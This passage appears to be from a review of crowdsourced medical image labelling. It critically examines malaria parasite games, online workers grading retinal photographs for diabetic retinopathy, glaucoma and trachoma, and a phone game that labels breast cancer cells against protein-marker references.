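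Adding players mainly reduced false negatives. When the researchers pooled players from the largest game, starting with the weakest, sensitivity passed 95% once the group had 15 members. Specificity, which determines the rate of false positives, started high and barely changed. Mavandadi and colleagues nevertheless call the gain in sensitivity important on the grounds that about 60% of reported malaria cases in sub-Saharan Africa are false positives.

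Combining software with players meant that people had to label only about a tenth of the cells, but the combined system still missed about 50 of the 471 infected cells. Players missed about six of these. The software labelled the other 44 or so healthy and did not rank them among its uncertain cells, so players never saw them.

### MalariaSpot

MalariaSpot used images of thick blood smears, and anyone could play. In the month after its launch, more than 6,000 people from 95 countries visited the site, and players completed 12,105 games and clicked 270,207 times. However, Luengo-Oroz and colleagues had only 28 distinct images, all showing blood infected with *P. falciparum* at medium to low density, so the experiment could not test whether players would find no parasites in uninfected blood.

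Players got immediate feedback on each click, and those who found every parasite within the one-minute limit moved on to another image. Players succeeded in about a third of attempts, and nearly 79% of clicks landed on a parasite.

Two people rarely click on exactly the same pixel, so the researchers grouped clicks closer together than the size of a typical parasite and treated each group as one object. If the object was something else, such as a white blood cell, they called it a phantom parasite. They then applied a quorum rule, which accepts an object if players marked it in at least X out of Y games. To find good values of X and Y, they drew 1,000 random sets of up to 30 games for each combination and scored the results on every image.

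The best quorum was less than half of the games (three out of seven, or four out of ten), probably because players often ran out of time before reaching every parasite but rarely marked the same wrong object.

With the best quorum, seven games scored 90%, ten scored 95% and 22 scored 99%. The last figure is the source of the claim that 22 untrained games give 99% "counting accuracy". The score is a discrimination index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and it can differ a good deal from the accuracy of the count. Suppose an image contains 20 parasites and 100 phantoms, and the false-positive rate is the share of phantoms accepted. If the crowd accepts all the parasites and one phantom, the index is 100% − 1% = 99%, but the count is 21, which is 5% too high. If the crowd misses two parasites and accepts two phantoms, the count is correct but the index is 88%.

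The researchers also fitted a formula to their results:

index = 1 − e^−(0.69 + 0.24g + 0.13gt),

where g is the number of games and t is the number of levels, or images, that the players had completed. For players who had completed none, it gives 61% for a single game and 91% for seven. Each extra game removes about a fifth of the remaining error. The formula reaches 99% at 17 games, while the actual crowds needed 22, so it is too optimistic near the top. One possible reason is that a few objects misled many players, in which case the last errors would shrink more slowly than the first.

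The second headline figure is that 13 games were enough if the players had one minute of "training", meaning that they had already completed one level. Since only about a third of attempts succeeded, these players had more talent or care than the rest as well as more practice, and the experiment can't separate the two. The same applies to the figure of four games for players who had all completed four levels.

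The researchers chose the best quorum for each group size using the known answers to the same 28 images on which they reported the score. A laboratory with new slides would have to fix the quorum in advance and could expect a somewhat lower score. Its players would also get no right-or-wrong feedback during play. Players in the study made more than 20,000 attempts at the 28 images, so frequent players must have seen some of them repeatedly and may have remembered where the parasites were.

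The result still has some value. About seven games were enough to match an existing automatic counting program, and the crowd exposed a parasite that the answer key had left out. But having thousands of players only makes the estimate of player ability more precise. It doesn't show how the method would work on images other than the 28 tested. The project's entry on a European citizen-science website, EU-Citizen.Science's *Malaria Spot*, nevertheless describes the outcome as "a perfect parasite count".

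### Telling species apart

The Madrid group behind MalariaSpot then moved on to identifying parasite species. In a 2018 study, its volunteers could distinguish four stages of the parasite's life in images of thin smears, but had more trouble with gametocytes, the sexual stage that mosquitoes pick up. The group ran a larger test with a new game, MalariaSpot Bubbles, which it launched in April 2016 and reported on in 2019. By July 2016, more than 25,000 people had played it and made 596,235 decisions.

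The game showed an infected red cell next to reference pictures of the possible species, and the player chose one. Players began with two species, and each of the next three levels added another. They took about two seconds per decision and were right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of individual answers that were correct for each species, first at the level where it was introduced and then with all five species as options. With five options, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

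| Species | At its first level | With five choices |
|---|---|---|
| *P. falciparum* | 79% (two choices) | 81% |
| *P. vivax* | 83% (two choices) | 61% |
| *P. ovale* | 79% (three choices) | 69% |
| *P. malariae* | 62% (four choices) | 57% |
| *P. knowlesi* | 45% (five choices) | 45% |

The researchers then simulated groups of up to 40 players and took each group's most frequent answer. 14 players were enough for 99.9% accuracy with two species, and 15 were enough with three. With four species, 25 players reached 99%. With all five, accuracy levelled off at 80% from 17 players onward.

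That plateau seems to come from errors that players shared. Players identified *P. knowlesi* correctly 45% of the time and mistook it for *P. malariae* 29% of the time. If those rates applied equally to every image, the correct answer would usually be the most popular one in a group of 40, and overall accuracy would be well above 90%. A plateau at 80% suggests that the most popular answer was wrong on some images. Expert microscopists also confuse these two species, because their young forms look very similar.

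This study had a better reference standard than the earlier games because a DNA test (PCR) had confirmed the species on each slide. But its images were easier than those in a clinic. The 114 images came from only 20 blood smears, and the researchers picked the parasites that showed the features of their species most clearly. They left out mixed infections, bad staining and all but one stage of the parasite's life cycle. Every cell was infected, so players never had to decide whether a parasite was present.

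### From cells to patients

A crowd can score well on single cells and still leave a doctor unsure whether a patient has malaria. Suppose one red cell in 1,000 is infected and the crowd wrongly flags 1% of healthy cells. Among 1,000 cells, it will flag about ten healthy ones and at most one infected one, so at most one flagged cell in 11 contains a parasite.

The false-alarm rate in the largest BioGames experiment was 0.95%, close to the rate in this example. Precision was still 97% because 22% of the test cells were infected, a far higher share than in most patients' blood. If only one cell in 1,000 were infected, precision would fall to about 9% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

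Mavandadi and colleagues argued that diagnosing a patient is easier than diagnosing a cell, because a smear contains thousands of cells and mistakes on some of them need not change the overall diagnosis. This holds for heavy infections, but for light ones it depends on how many cells the crowd examines. If the crowd wrongly flags 1% of healthy cells, it will flag about 10 of 1,000 cells from a healthy person on average, and usually between 4 and 16. If one cell in 1,000 is infected, the average rises only to about 11. That difference is much smaller than the chance variation, so no cut-off can reliably distinguish a lightly infected patient from a healthy one using 1,000 cells.

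In the same laboratory's nine-expert study, Mavandadi and colleagues treat the number of flagged cells as random, with a slightly higher rate for infected smears than for healthy ones. If 0.5% of the cells are infected and the reader has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, the reader must examine more than 2,000 cells to detect 80% of infected smears while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of healthy ones. If 0.1% of the cells are infected, the reader must examine about 48,000 under the same model.

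Reducing false alarms helps much more than adding cells. If the reader wrongly flagged only one healthy cell in 10,000, 3,000 cells would be enough. Calling a smear infected when at least two cells are flagged would catch about 84% of infections affecting 0.1% of cells and misclassify about 4% of healthy smears.

Even this assumes that every slide has the same false-alarm rate. A badly stained or dirty slide will probably produce more false alarms than a clean one. A healthy slide with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% produces as many flags as an infected slide with a rate of 1%, and examining more cells only makes the wrong diagnosis more certain. Tek and colleagues had already argued in 2009 that researchers should report results per specimen and include healthy specimens and other blood disorders in their tests.

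A more promising arrangement is to let the first reader flag too many cells and have a specialist check them. Checking ten or eleven suspicious cells takes far less time than checking all 1,000, and Mavandadi and colleagues suggested using players' labels to guide a local expert this way. The evidence that this works comes from software rather than players. In *A Malaria Diagnostic Tool Based on Computer Vision Screening*, a program ranked thousands of suspicious spots in each blood sample, and two microscopists judged whether the patient had malaria after seeing only the top 128. Of 19 infected samples, one microscopist missed one and the other missed two, and neither raised a false alarm on the 12 healthy samples. With only 31 samples, the true error rates could be considerably higher.

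The rule for turning flags into a diagnosis also needs to be tested separately. In *Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application*, the app at first averaged the scores of all suspected parasites and ignored how many there were. Performance was much higher when the researchers instead called a patient positive if the number of suspected parasites passed a threshold. They tried this only after the main study, so the threshold rule still needed a test on new patients.

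### Whether the games reached clinics

Neither game seems to have entered routine diagnosis. In 2012 the BioGames team planned to introduce its platform at clinical sites in countries such as Mozambique, Malawi and Brazil, according to Kromhout. Feng and Ozcan report that on World Malaria Day 2014 the team released a training game for diagnosticians, using a library of 2,888 cells labelled with the nine experts' combined answers. Players label about 500 cells, then get a score and a list of the ones they got wrong.

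MalariaSpot came closer to clinical use. In a field test in Mozambique, the Madrid group photographed a thick smear, uploaded the images, had volunteers analyse them and sent back the result, all within 15 minutes. This showed that the system could be fast enough, but not that its diagnoses were correct. Luengo-Oroz and colleagues had described the original game as a tool for counting parasites, not for diagnosing malaria, and said they could draw no conclusions about very light infections. In 2014 the group made a similar game about tuberculosis, TuberSpot. As of 2020, MalariaSpot belonged to a social enterprise called Spotlab, according to EU-Citizen.Science.

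Competition probably explains part of this. Rapid tests detect malaria proteins in a drop of blood without a microscope, and in 2012 they cost between 50 cents and two dollars each. They can't count parasites, but many clinics mainly need to know whether a patient has malaria. Developers have turned to automation where microscopy is still necessary. The miLab device prepares and stains the smear, photographs it and uses AI to look for parasites. *AI-supported automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis* covers 2,201 samples from patients with fever in Ethiopia and Ghana, and *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites* (2026) compares the device with PCR at a hospital in Ghana.

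Machines of this kind can also examine enough cells to detect a light infection. The microscope in *Octopi 2.0* scans about a million blood cells per minute. Its developers imaged 905 million red cells from 213 clinical samples, an average of more than four million per sample, compared with 7,829 in the entire BioGames collection.

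## Retinal photographs graded by paid online workers

England's diabetic eye screening programme produces about 13 million retinal photographs a year, and up to three trained graders review each one, according to *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*. Most screened eyes are healthy, so researchers hoped that online workers could identify the healthy ones cheaply and leave the rest to specialists. This task is harder than the malaria games because a BioGames player judged one cell at a time, while a worker reading a retinal photograph has to search the whole back of the eye for what may be a single faint dot.

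### What graders look for

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and people often notice nothing until it is advanced. The earliest sign is usually a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall that looks like a red dot. Leaking vessels also produce haemorrhages, which are larger red blots, and hard exudates, which are yellow deposits. At the most dangerous stage, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed into the eye.

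The UK screening scale has three stages of retinopathy: background, pre-proliferative and proliferative. Researchers translated these for online workers as mild, moderate and severe. Messidor, a public collection of 1,200 photographs from people with diabetes, uses a scale based on counting.

| Messidor grade | Signs in the photograph | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No microaneurysms or haemorrhages | 546 |
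| 1 | 1 to 5 microaneurysms, no haemorrhages | 153 |
| 2 | 6 to 14 microaneurysms or 1 to 4 haemorrhages, no new vessels | 247 |
| 3 | 15 or more microaneurysms, 5 or more haemorrhages, or new vessels | 254 |

Brady, Mudie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Consensus Scoring of Crowdsourced Data Using the Rasch Model* that an eye with 16 microaneurysms gets Messidor's highest grade, although most clinical scales could treat it as minimal disease.

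### Severe and mild abnormalities

Danny Mitry and colleagues at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London ran the 2013 study, *Crowdsourcing as a Novel Technique for Retinal Fundus Photography Classification*. Four experts chose 100 photographs from a health study in Norfolk: 30 normal, 60 mildly abnormal and 10 severely abnormal, with abnormalities from several diseases, not only diabetes. The researchers showed workers two normal photographs and asked whether the one being graded had any features these lacked, so workers didn't have to make a diagnosis. Twenty workers read each photograph. The team tried four combinations of pay and required experience, twice each. In the cheapest version, workers completed 2,000 readings in under a day for $60.

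Individual workers' sensitivity was at least 96% for severe abnormalities in all eight runs, but only 61% to 79% for mild ones. The majority of workers got all ten severe images right in every run, though with only ten images, the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score reaches down to 69%. For mild abnormalities, the majority was right on 58% to 96% of images, depending on the run. In the run that reached 96%, the majority also called half of the normal eyes abnormal or failed to reach a verdict on them.

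That run used the most experienced workers, who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with a 99% approval rate. This group had the lowest AUC of the four in both trials, 0.70 and 0.67. They caught the most disease but also raised the most false alarms. Their experience was in online piecework rather than grading retinal photographs, and they may have reported anything doubtful to protect their approval rates.

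These AUCs appear to come from single yes-or-no answers rather than the share of workers who said "abnormal". For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The experienced workers' first run had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 64%, which gives 0.70. An AUC calculated from vote shares is usually higher because it also uses the difference between 11 votes out of 20 and 19 out of 20. Later studies switched between the two kinds, which makes some of their progress look larger than it was.

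No specialists took the same test. Mitry's team cited other research in which experts, looking at different images, found 87% to 95% of particular kinds of lesion, well above the crowd's sensitivity for mild abnormalities.

### Healthy optic discs that workers called diseased

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors can see the damage at the optic disc, the pale circle where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc's rim of nerve tissue becomes thin or notched. The rim's normal width varies from person to person, so anyone grading the photographs needs to know what healthy discs look like.

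Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool*, showed workers four training images and asked them to judge whether discs had suspicious features that would warrant referral to a specialist. The set had 127 discs, 54 of them diseased. Twenty workers read each disc, and the researchers again ran each version of the task twice.

| Run | Sensitivity, single answers | Specificity, single answers | Diseased discs the majority got right | Healthy discs the majority got right |
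|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience needed, trial 1 | 89% | 36% | 100% | 11% |
| Some experience needed, trial 1 | 84% | 44% | 100% | 36% |
| No experience needed, trial 2 | 86% | 40% | 100% | 23% |
| Some experience needed, trial 2 | 87% | 36% | 100% | 8% |

As the jury theorem predicts, voting removed the remaining misses on diseased discs but also most of the correct answers on healthy ones, because most workers thought the healthy discs looked suspicious. In three of the four runs, the majority vote was right on fewer discs overall than single answers were. In the last run, it was right on about 47% of discs, compared with 58% for single answers.

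The healthy discs should have been easy to classify, because the researchers kept only those that every grader had called normal. The question about referral may have encouraged workers to be cautious, and four training images can't show how much healthy discs vary. Mitry and colleagues concluded that future instructions should better explain the range of normal features.

Requiring 60% of the votes for a verdict of "diseased" would have helped a little without missing any diseased discs, because each received at least that share. But the researchers could only have discovered this from discs whose diagnosis they already knew.

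### Drawing boxes around lesions

In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016) had workers mark where the abnormality was. They reused the 100 photographs from 2013, keeping 16 for training. Workers first classified each of the other 84 as healthy or unhealthy, then dragged rectangles around anything abnormal. The workers formed three groups: ordinary workers, workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, and ordinary workers who had to score at least 80% in the training exercise to take part. In total, 64 workers supplied 5,389 annotations.

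Single answers had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 71%, and the reported AUC was 0.93. Mitry and colleagues compared that AUC with the figure of about 0.70 from their 2013 study and credited the improvement to training. However, the AUC for single answers is the average of their sensitivity and specificity, 0.79, so the 0.93 must come from a graded score, presumably the vote share. The comparable figure of 0.79 is within the range of 0.67 to 0.81 across the eight runs in 2013.

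Compulsory training had a mixed effect. The group that received it had the highest AUC, 0.94, but its majority vote was correct for only 15 of the 24 normal photographs (63%), compared with at least 90% for the other groups. The trained workers could still rank diseased eyes above healthy ones, but they had become more likely to call an eye unhealthy.

Mitry and colleagues combined the workers' rectangles by counting a pixel as abnormal if at least a quarter of the workers had enclosed it. The result had a median overlap of 0.59 with the expert's annotation. They call this a Dice coefficient but define it as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either annotation, which is a stricter measure. If they calculated it that way, the Dice score would be 2 × 0.59 / 1.59, or about 0.74. They chose the one-quarter threshold using the same 60 abnormal images that they used for scoring.

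The data don't fully support the claim that lay annotation is "comparable" to a clinician's. An overlap of 0.59 could be close to the overlap between two clinicians, since rectangles fit irregular lesions badly, but the study didn't measure that. After each image, the website also showed workers what most other people had marked. This may have helped them learn, but it could just as easily have spread a common mistake.

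### From detecting disease to grading it

A screening service needs to know how severe the disease is, because an eye with new vessels needs treatment soon, while an eye with two microaneurysms may only need another photograph next year. Brady, Villanti and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Grading of Fundus Photographs for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Crowdsourcing*, tested both detection and severity grading on the same 19 teaching photographs. Two retinal surgeons had graded seven as normal and 12 as diseased, settling their disagreements by discussion. Ten workers read each image, for ten cents per reading, and could move the mouse over six labelled examples beside it.

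The researchers repeated the task with more answer options each time.

| Options | Single answers correct | Crowd labels correct | Average time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, abnormal | 81% | 17 of 19 | 25 seconds |
| Normal, mild to moderate, severe | 64% | 12 of 19 | 51 seconds |
| Normal, mild, moderate, severe | 51% | 11 of 19 | 55 seconds |

Guessing explains only part of the drop in accuracy. A random guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. But if workers either knew the answer or guessed at random, their accuracy would mean that they knew it for 63% of readings with two options, 47% with three and 35% with four.

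With four options, the crowd labelled all seven normal eyes correctly. It also recognised all 12 diseased eyes as diseased but misjudged the stage of eight, including all four mild cases and one severe case that it labelled mild. The perfect sensitivity for any disease is encouraging, but with 12 diseased images the 95% confidence interval has a lower bound of about 74%. The images were also clear, hand-picked photographs that illustrated textbook signs.

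To test whether a larger crowd would do better, Brady and colleagues took one typical photograph from each of the four categories and collected 500 readings of each. They then drew 50 random groups of each size, up to 50 workers. The AUC was 0.98 for telling normal from abnormal but only 0.63 when workers had to name the severity. Workers tended to call every diseased eye moderate. The AUC was 0.85 for the moderate image, 0.73 for the severe one and 0.57 for the mild one.

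Adding workers usually stopped helping at seven to ten, because the workers shared the habit of wrongly answering "moderate". In the 2013 Moorfields study, the best group size was between 11 and 20. Neither figure is a general rule. The 0.98 describes only how well people could tell one normal photograph from three diseased ones, regardless of how many people read each photograph.

The researchers then tried to improve the four-option task. They added a second normal example, because workers had mistaken healthy vessels behind the retina for disease. They also explained that even one microaneurysm counts as abnormal, and let workers enlarge the image. But the number of correct crowd labels fell from 11 to eight. It returned to 11 when the researchers admitted only workers with a 99% approval rate, and stayed at 11 when they used Amazon's "photo moderation masters", who cost $1.95 per image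 instead of $1.10.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 26% to 53%, but those figures use the average of the ten grades instead of the most frequent one. With averaging, workers graded five, four, ten and seven images correctly in the four versions of the task. A single worker who gave high grades throughout halved the second version's score from eight to four. Brady and colleagues conclude that using the most frequent grade is generally better, and when they did so, none of their changes beat the original task.

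### The test on 1,200 photographs

The 2017 study used the whole Messidor collection and went back to a yes-or-no question. Brady and colleagues counted grades 0 and 1 as normal (699 images) and grades 2 and 3 as abnormal (501). They posted every image for ten readings on March 13, 2015, and 281 workers finished all 12,000 in 68 minutes, at a total cost of $1,440.

The crowd label was "abnormal" if at least five of the ten workers said so. It was right on 906 images (75.5%), and its sensitivity and specificity were also 75.5%. This accuracy is well below the 17 out of 19 from the earlier study, and is a better guide to how such a crowd performs on ordinary photographs.

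It is also less than one would expect from ten people. The median worker was right 64.7% of the time. Suppose that every worker has this accuracy on every image and that their errors are independent. A normal image then gets the right label if at least six of the ten workers are right, which has a probability of 74.5%. An abnormal image needs only five, because ties count as abnormal, and the probability is 90.1%. The expected accuracy is

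(699 × 74.5% + 501 × 90.1%) / 1,200 = 81.0%.

The crowd fell short by five to six percentage points. All of the shortfall was on abnormal images, where the crowd scored 75.5% instead of 90.1%.

Shared errors would explain this, but the calculation doesn't prove that workers made them. The median counts a worker who read one image as much as one who read hundreds, so it may differ from the share of all answers that were right. If that share was only 62%, independent errors would also produce a crowd accuracy of about 76%. Workers may also have recognised normal eyes better than abnormal ones, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show.

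### Weighting the workers

Brady and colleagues next tried giving better workers more influence. They moved the task to a new website, where people graded images in sets of ten. They posted the collection twice more, once in colour and once in a grey version that removes red light, which can make lesions easier to see. This took ten days and cost another $2,558. With the first batch included, each image now had up to 30 readings.

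They used a random half of the images, with the known answers, to estimate each worker's ability with the Rasch model. Each worker's weight was their odds of getting an image of average difficulty right. For independent voters, theory recommends the log of these odds, which would give someone who flips a coin a weight of zero. Using the odds themselves gives that person a weight of one, and someone who is usually wrong still counts slightly in favour of the answer they give. The middle half of the workers had weights between about 0.6 and 1.5, so most votes counted roughly the same.

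On the other 600 images, the weighted vote was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the original majority vote. Weighting isn't the only possible cause of the difference, because the weighted vote also used more readings per image, took some of them from the new website, and left out workers who had graded fewer than ten training images.

The AUCs are a fairer comparison, at 0.89 without weights and 0.91 with them on the same readings. The abstract lists the 0.91 after an AUC of 0.75 for majority vote, which makes the weights look much more effective than they were. The 0.75 is another average of sensitivity and specificity from yes-or-no labels, while the 0.89 and 0.91 come from graded scores. Most of the gain from 0.75 to 0.91 therefore came from collecting more answers and keeping the graded score instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

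Keeping the score also let the researchers choose a cut-off. The most accurate cut-off classified 85.0% of images correctly, with a sensitivity of 81.1% and a specificity of 87.8%. Another caught 90.3% of the abnormal eyes but wrongly flagged almost a third of the normal ones (a specificity of 68.5%).

### Images that nearly everyone got wrong

The Rasch model also estimates each image's difficulty, so Brady and colleagues could look at the 20 hardest images. Up to 30 workers had read each of these, and at most two per image gave the answer that the researchers counted as correct.

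Nearly all of the mistakes were false alarms. The misjudged photographs mostly had Messidor grades of 0 or 1 but showed something that looked wrong, such as patches of wasted tissue at the back of the eye or a naevus, which is a harmless mole inside the eye. Workers noticed these features and called the eye abnormal because they had no way of knowing that diabetes hadn't caused them. The images that everyone got right generally had conspicuous yellow exudates.

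Some of these "errors" may come from the reference standard rather than the workers. The most common grade among the 20 hardest images was 1, meaning one to five microaneurysms, which the study counted as normal. But the workers had learned from examples based on the UK scale, and in the 2014 study the same group had told workers that a single microaneurysm is abnormal. A worker who called a grade 1 image abnormal could therefore have applied the scale correctly and still been marked wrong. This mismatch had little effect on the overall results, since excluding all grade 1 images raised the weighted AUC only from 0.91 to 0.92 and didn't change the unweighted AUC.

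### The crowd as a first reader

No crowd in these studies could replace a grader. The researchers mostly proposed using the crowd as a first reader, with a specialist checking the photographs it flagged, as the BioGames team had suggested for malaria. If 100 of 1,000 eyes had significant disease and the crowd worked at the cut-off with 90.3% sensitivity, it would pass about 374 photographs to the specialist, including 90 of diseased eyes, and miss about ten diseased eyes.

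In *A Virtual Reading Center Model Using Crowdsourcing to Grade Photographs for Trachoma*, Brady, Cockrell and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement on another disease, trachoma. This infection causes small lumps called follicles under the upper eyelid and can lead to blindness. As it becomes rare, local graders see too few cases to maintain their skills. Seven workers graded each of 2,299 eyelid photographs from Tanzania, only 56 of which showed active disease.

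The researchers used half of the images to set the cut-off. In that half, the crowd found 21 of the 23 diseased eyelids but flagged 196 images, so only about one flag in nine was correct. A skilled grader then reviewed the flagged images in about 30 minutes and removed nearly all the false alarms, but also rejected three real cases. In the other half, the grader had to read 205 of 1,150 images, 82% fewer than without the crowd.

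The abstract gives the final sensitivity on that second half as 99% and the specificity as 76%, but these are almost certainly swapped. A specificity of 76% would mean more than 250 false alarms, while the estimated prevalence of 2.70% means the system labelled only 31 images as diseased. The reported kappa of 0.775 fits about 25 of the 33 cases detected, eight missed and six false alarms. The estimated prevalence was close to the true 2.87% partly because the false alarms offset most of the missed cases. This accuracy is good enough for a survey of how common trachoma is in a district, but not for deciding which children to treat.

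Brady and colleagues expected AI to contribute to or replace human grading of such images, and suggested that health programmes could use crowdsourcing in the meantime. Bearden-Muse, Presley and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Recorders with a Manual to Take High-Quality Trachoma Photographs*, sent 7,064 smartphone photographs from South Sudan to certified graders in Ethiopia rather than to a crowd or an AI system.

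### Automated screening takes over

Software came to do the diabetic retinopathy grading that researchers had planned for the crowd. Scotland's screening programme has used software to sort photographs since 2011. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which analyses retinal photographs in a clinic without a doctor's review. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial with 900 patients, and cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using it. Brady's crowd had a specificity of 68.5% at a similar sensitivity. The two tests used different patients and definitions of disease, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the crowd had no obvious advantage over the software.

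The FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020 and has since cleared another, iPredict-DR. Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy* says any minimally skilled health worker can use iPredict-DR. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that three studies of another competing system, AEYE-DS, found sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94% when judged against expert graders.

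Researchers in retinal imaging still pool opinions, but from eye doctors instead of online workers. Google's researchers trained an early and influential retinal program on more than 128,000 images, labeled by majority vote of several ophthalmologists. Brady and colleagues suggested that weighting the votes might improve those labels too.

Automated screening has been approved but isn't routine everywhere. American doctors have been able to bill for it under its own code since 2021, yet fewer than 5% of diabetic patients were screened this way between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. In the UK, researchers working with the National Health Service tested programs on about 1.2 million images. One of the makers, Remidio, says its program found 87% of the cases that needed referral and about 97% of those with new vessels,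 according to *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy* in The New Indian Express. The UK National Screening Committee doesn't currently recommend automated grading for the diabetic eye programme, but it opened a consultation on new evidence in May 2026, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Poor photographs remain a problem for software. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that when a German hospital used IDx-DR on 875 patients, the program could classify only 63.4% of them. It couldn't analyse the images for 26.1%, and staff had no image for the remaining 10.5%. Online workers would probably not have solved this problem, because in the trachoma study they generally failed to recognise which photographs experts had judged too poor to grade.

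## Cell types in breast cancer tissue checked against protein markers

A breast tumour contains tumour cells mixed with lymphocytes, which are immune cells, and fibroblasts, which make the connective tissue (stroma) around the tumour. In some breast cancers, the number of lymphocytes in the tumour helps predict whether drugs that activate the immune system will work. Software can count the cells in a tumour if its developers have enough labelled examples to train it.

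In the retinal studies, the graders who set the reference standard looked at the same photographs as the crowd, so when the two disagreed, either could have been wrong. A cell's type can also be checked using the proteins it makes, which differ between cell types.

### Protein markers as a reference standard

Pathologists usually look at tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. They infer a cell's type from its size, shape and surroundings. Antibodies that attach to particular proteins give more direct evidence of its type.

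Klöckner, Cesur and colleagues (2026), in *Crowdsourcing enables robust cell annotation for breast cancer pathology*, scanned the same slice of tissue twice. They stained it with H&E for the first scan, then washed the stain out and applied antibodies for 32 markers for the second. Software then aligned the two images almost pixel for pixel.

Two breast pathologists viewed the images side by side and labelled each cell. A tumour cell had to look abnormal and contain a protein typical of the tissue in which breast cancer starts. A lymphocyte had to be small and carry an immune-cell protein such as CD4 or CD8. Fibroblasts were harder to define because muscle cells in blood vessel walls can carry the same markers, so the pathologists also relied on their spindle shape and position in the stroma.

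These labels are still expert opinions, although the experts had much more evidence than usual. The team tried assigning types automatically from the protein images, but the results sometimes didn't match what the pathologists saw. The two pathologists labelled different cells, with random cross-checks, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed. For fibroblasts, the standard also relies partly on the H&E image the crowd judged.

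### The Tilly game

The crowd labelled the cells by playing Tilly, a phone game from the Dutch company ChangeGamers in which the player is an apprentice pathologist. Each screen shows a patch of H&E-stained tissue about 0.07 mm wide with a yellow dot on one cell. The player drags that cell into a bucket for tumour cells, lymphocytes or fibroblasts.

A short tutorial in the first levels describes tumour cells as large and ragged, with a dark, uneven nucleus. Lymphocytes are small and round, about a third the size of tumour cells, and fibroblasts are spindle-shaped with a pale, elongated nucleus. Players can reread these descriptions on a cheat sheet, and the game repeats them after each level. Each level has 25 cells, and the cells get harder to classify as the player rises from trainee to senior pathologist.

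In June 2025, 280 people played a test version. They classed themselves as non-experts (no previous exposure to pathology images), semi-experts (such as medical students and researchers who work with these images) or experts (pathologists). The researchers spot-checked these claims and combined each group's answers by majority vote.

| | Non-experts | Semi-experts | Pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
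| Participants | 227 | 42 | 11 |
| Annotations | 132,696 | 23,075 | 6,249 |
| Different cells labelled | 8,045 | 4,125 | 1,700 |
| Median answers per cell | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the group's label | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| F1, tumour cells | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| F1, lymphocytes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| F1, fibroblasts | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate. About 60% of the scored cells were tumour cells, so labelling every cell as tumour would have been about 60% accurate.

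The pathologists agreed with one another more than the non-experts did, but their combined answers were hardly more accurate than the non-experts'. More of the pathologists' mistakes must have been ones they made in common, unless the cells they labeled happened to be harder.

All three groups did badly on fibroblasts. Non-experts found 43% of the fibroblasts, and only 39% of the cells they labeled as fibroblasts were correct. Their F1 score was therefore 0.41, compared with the 0.20 they would have scored by labeling every cell a fibroblast.

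This failure has little effect on overall accuracy because fibroblasts made up only 11% of the scored cells. If each cell type counts equally, average sensitivity is 71% for non-experts and 74% for each of the other two groups.

### Why each group made mistakes

The most common mistake was to call a fibroblast a tumour cell. Klöckner and colleagues show one that non-experts mislabelled, probably an activated fibroblast of the kind that tumours recruit. Its nucleus looked abnormal, and the tutorial describes tumour cells as having abnormal nuclei. A pathologist could have noticed that it had no visible cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) and lay in the stroma, but the tutorial hadn't taught players to look for either.

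Non-experts sometimes made the opposite mistake, labelling spindle-shaped tumour cells as fibroblasts. One such cell formed part of a tube with its neighbours, and another lay inside a nest of tumour cells. Both arrangements pointed to cancer, but players had learned to recognise fibroblasts by their shape. They seem to have followed the tutorial correctly, but it didn't cover these cells.

Pathologists seem to have mislabelled cells by comparing them with their neighbours. They labelled one lymphocyte a fibroblast, perhaps because it was longer and had a less dense nucleus than the lymphocytes around it. The protein image showed CD4, which identified the cell as an immune cell. Klöckner and colleagues suggest assessing a cell's own size and shape before comparing it with others. All groups struggled where lymphocytes crowded the stroma.

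### Training a classifier on crowd labels

The crowd labels were meant for training software, so the researchers trained two copies of the same neural network, one on the marker-based labels and one on the non-experts' labels. They tested both on two tissue samples kept out of training.

The network trained on marker-based labels classified 90% of cells correctly, and the one trained on crowd labels 82%, the same as the crowd. This suggests that the crowd's errors were systematic. If players usually label cells that look like activated fibroblasts as tumour cells, the network learns to do the same. Had the 18% of wrong labels been random, most such cells would still have been labelled "fibroblast", and the network could have learned the right answer.

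Using only the most accurate 30% of players left the accuracy at 82% and raised the F1 from 0.82 to 0.83. Even the better players evidently made many of the same mistakes. Both versions of the network did worst on fibroblasts, so crowd labels can't fully explain the poor results for that category. Fibroblasts are harder to recognise, and the training set had fewer of them.

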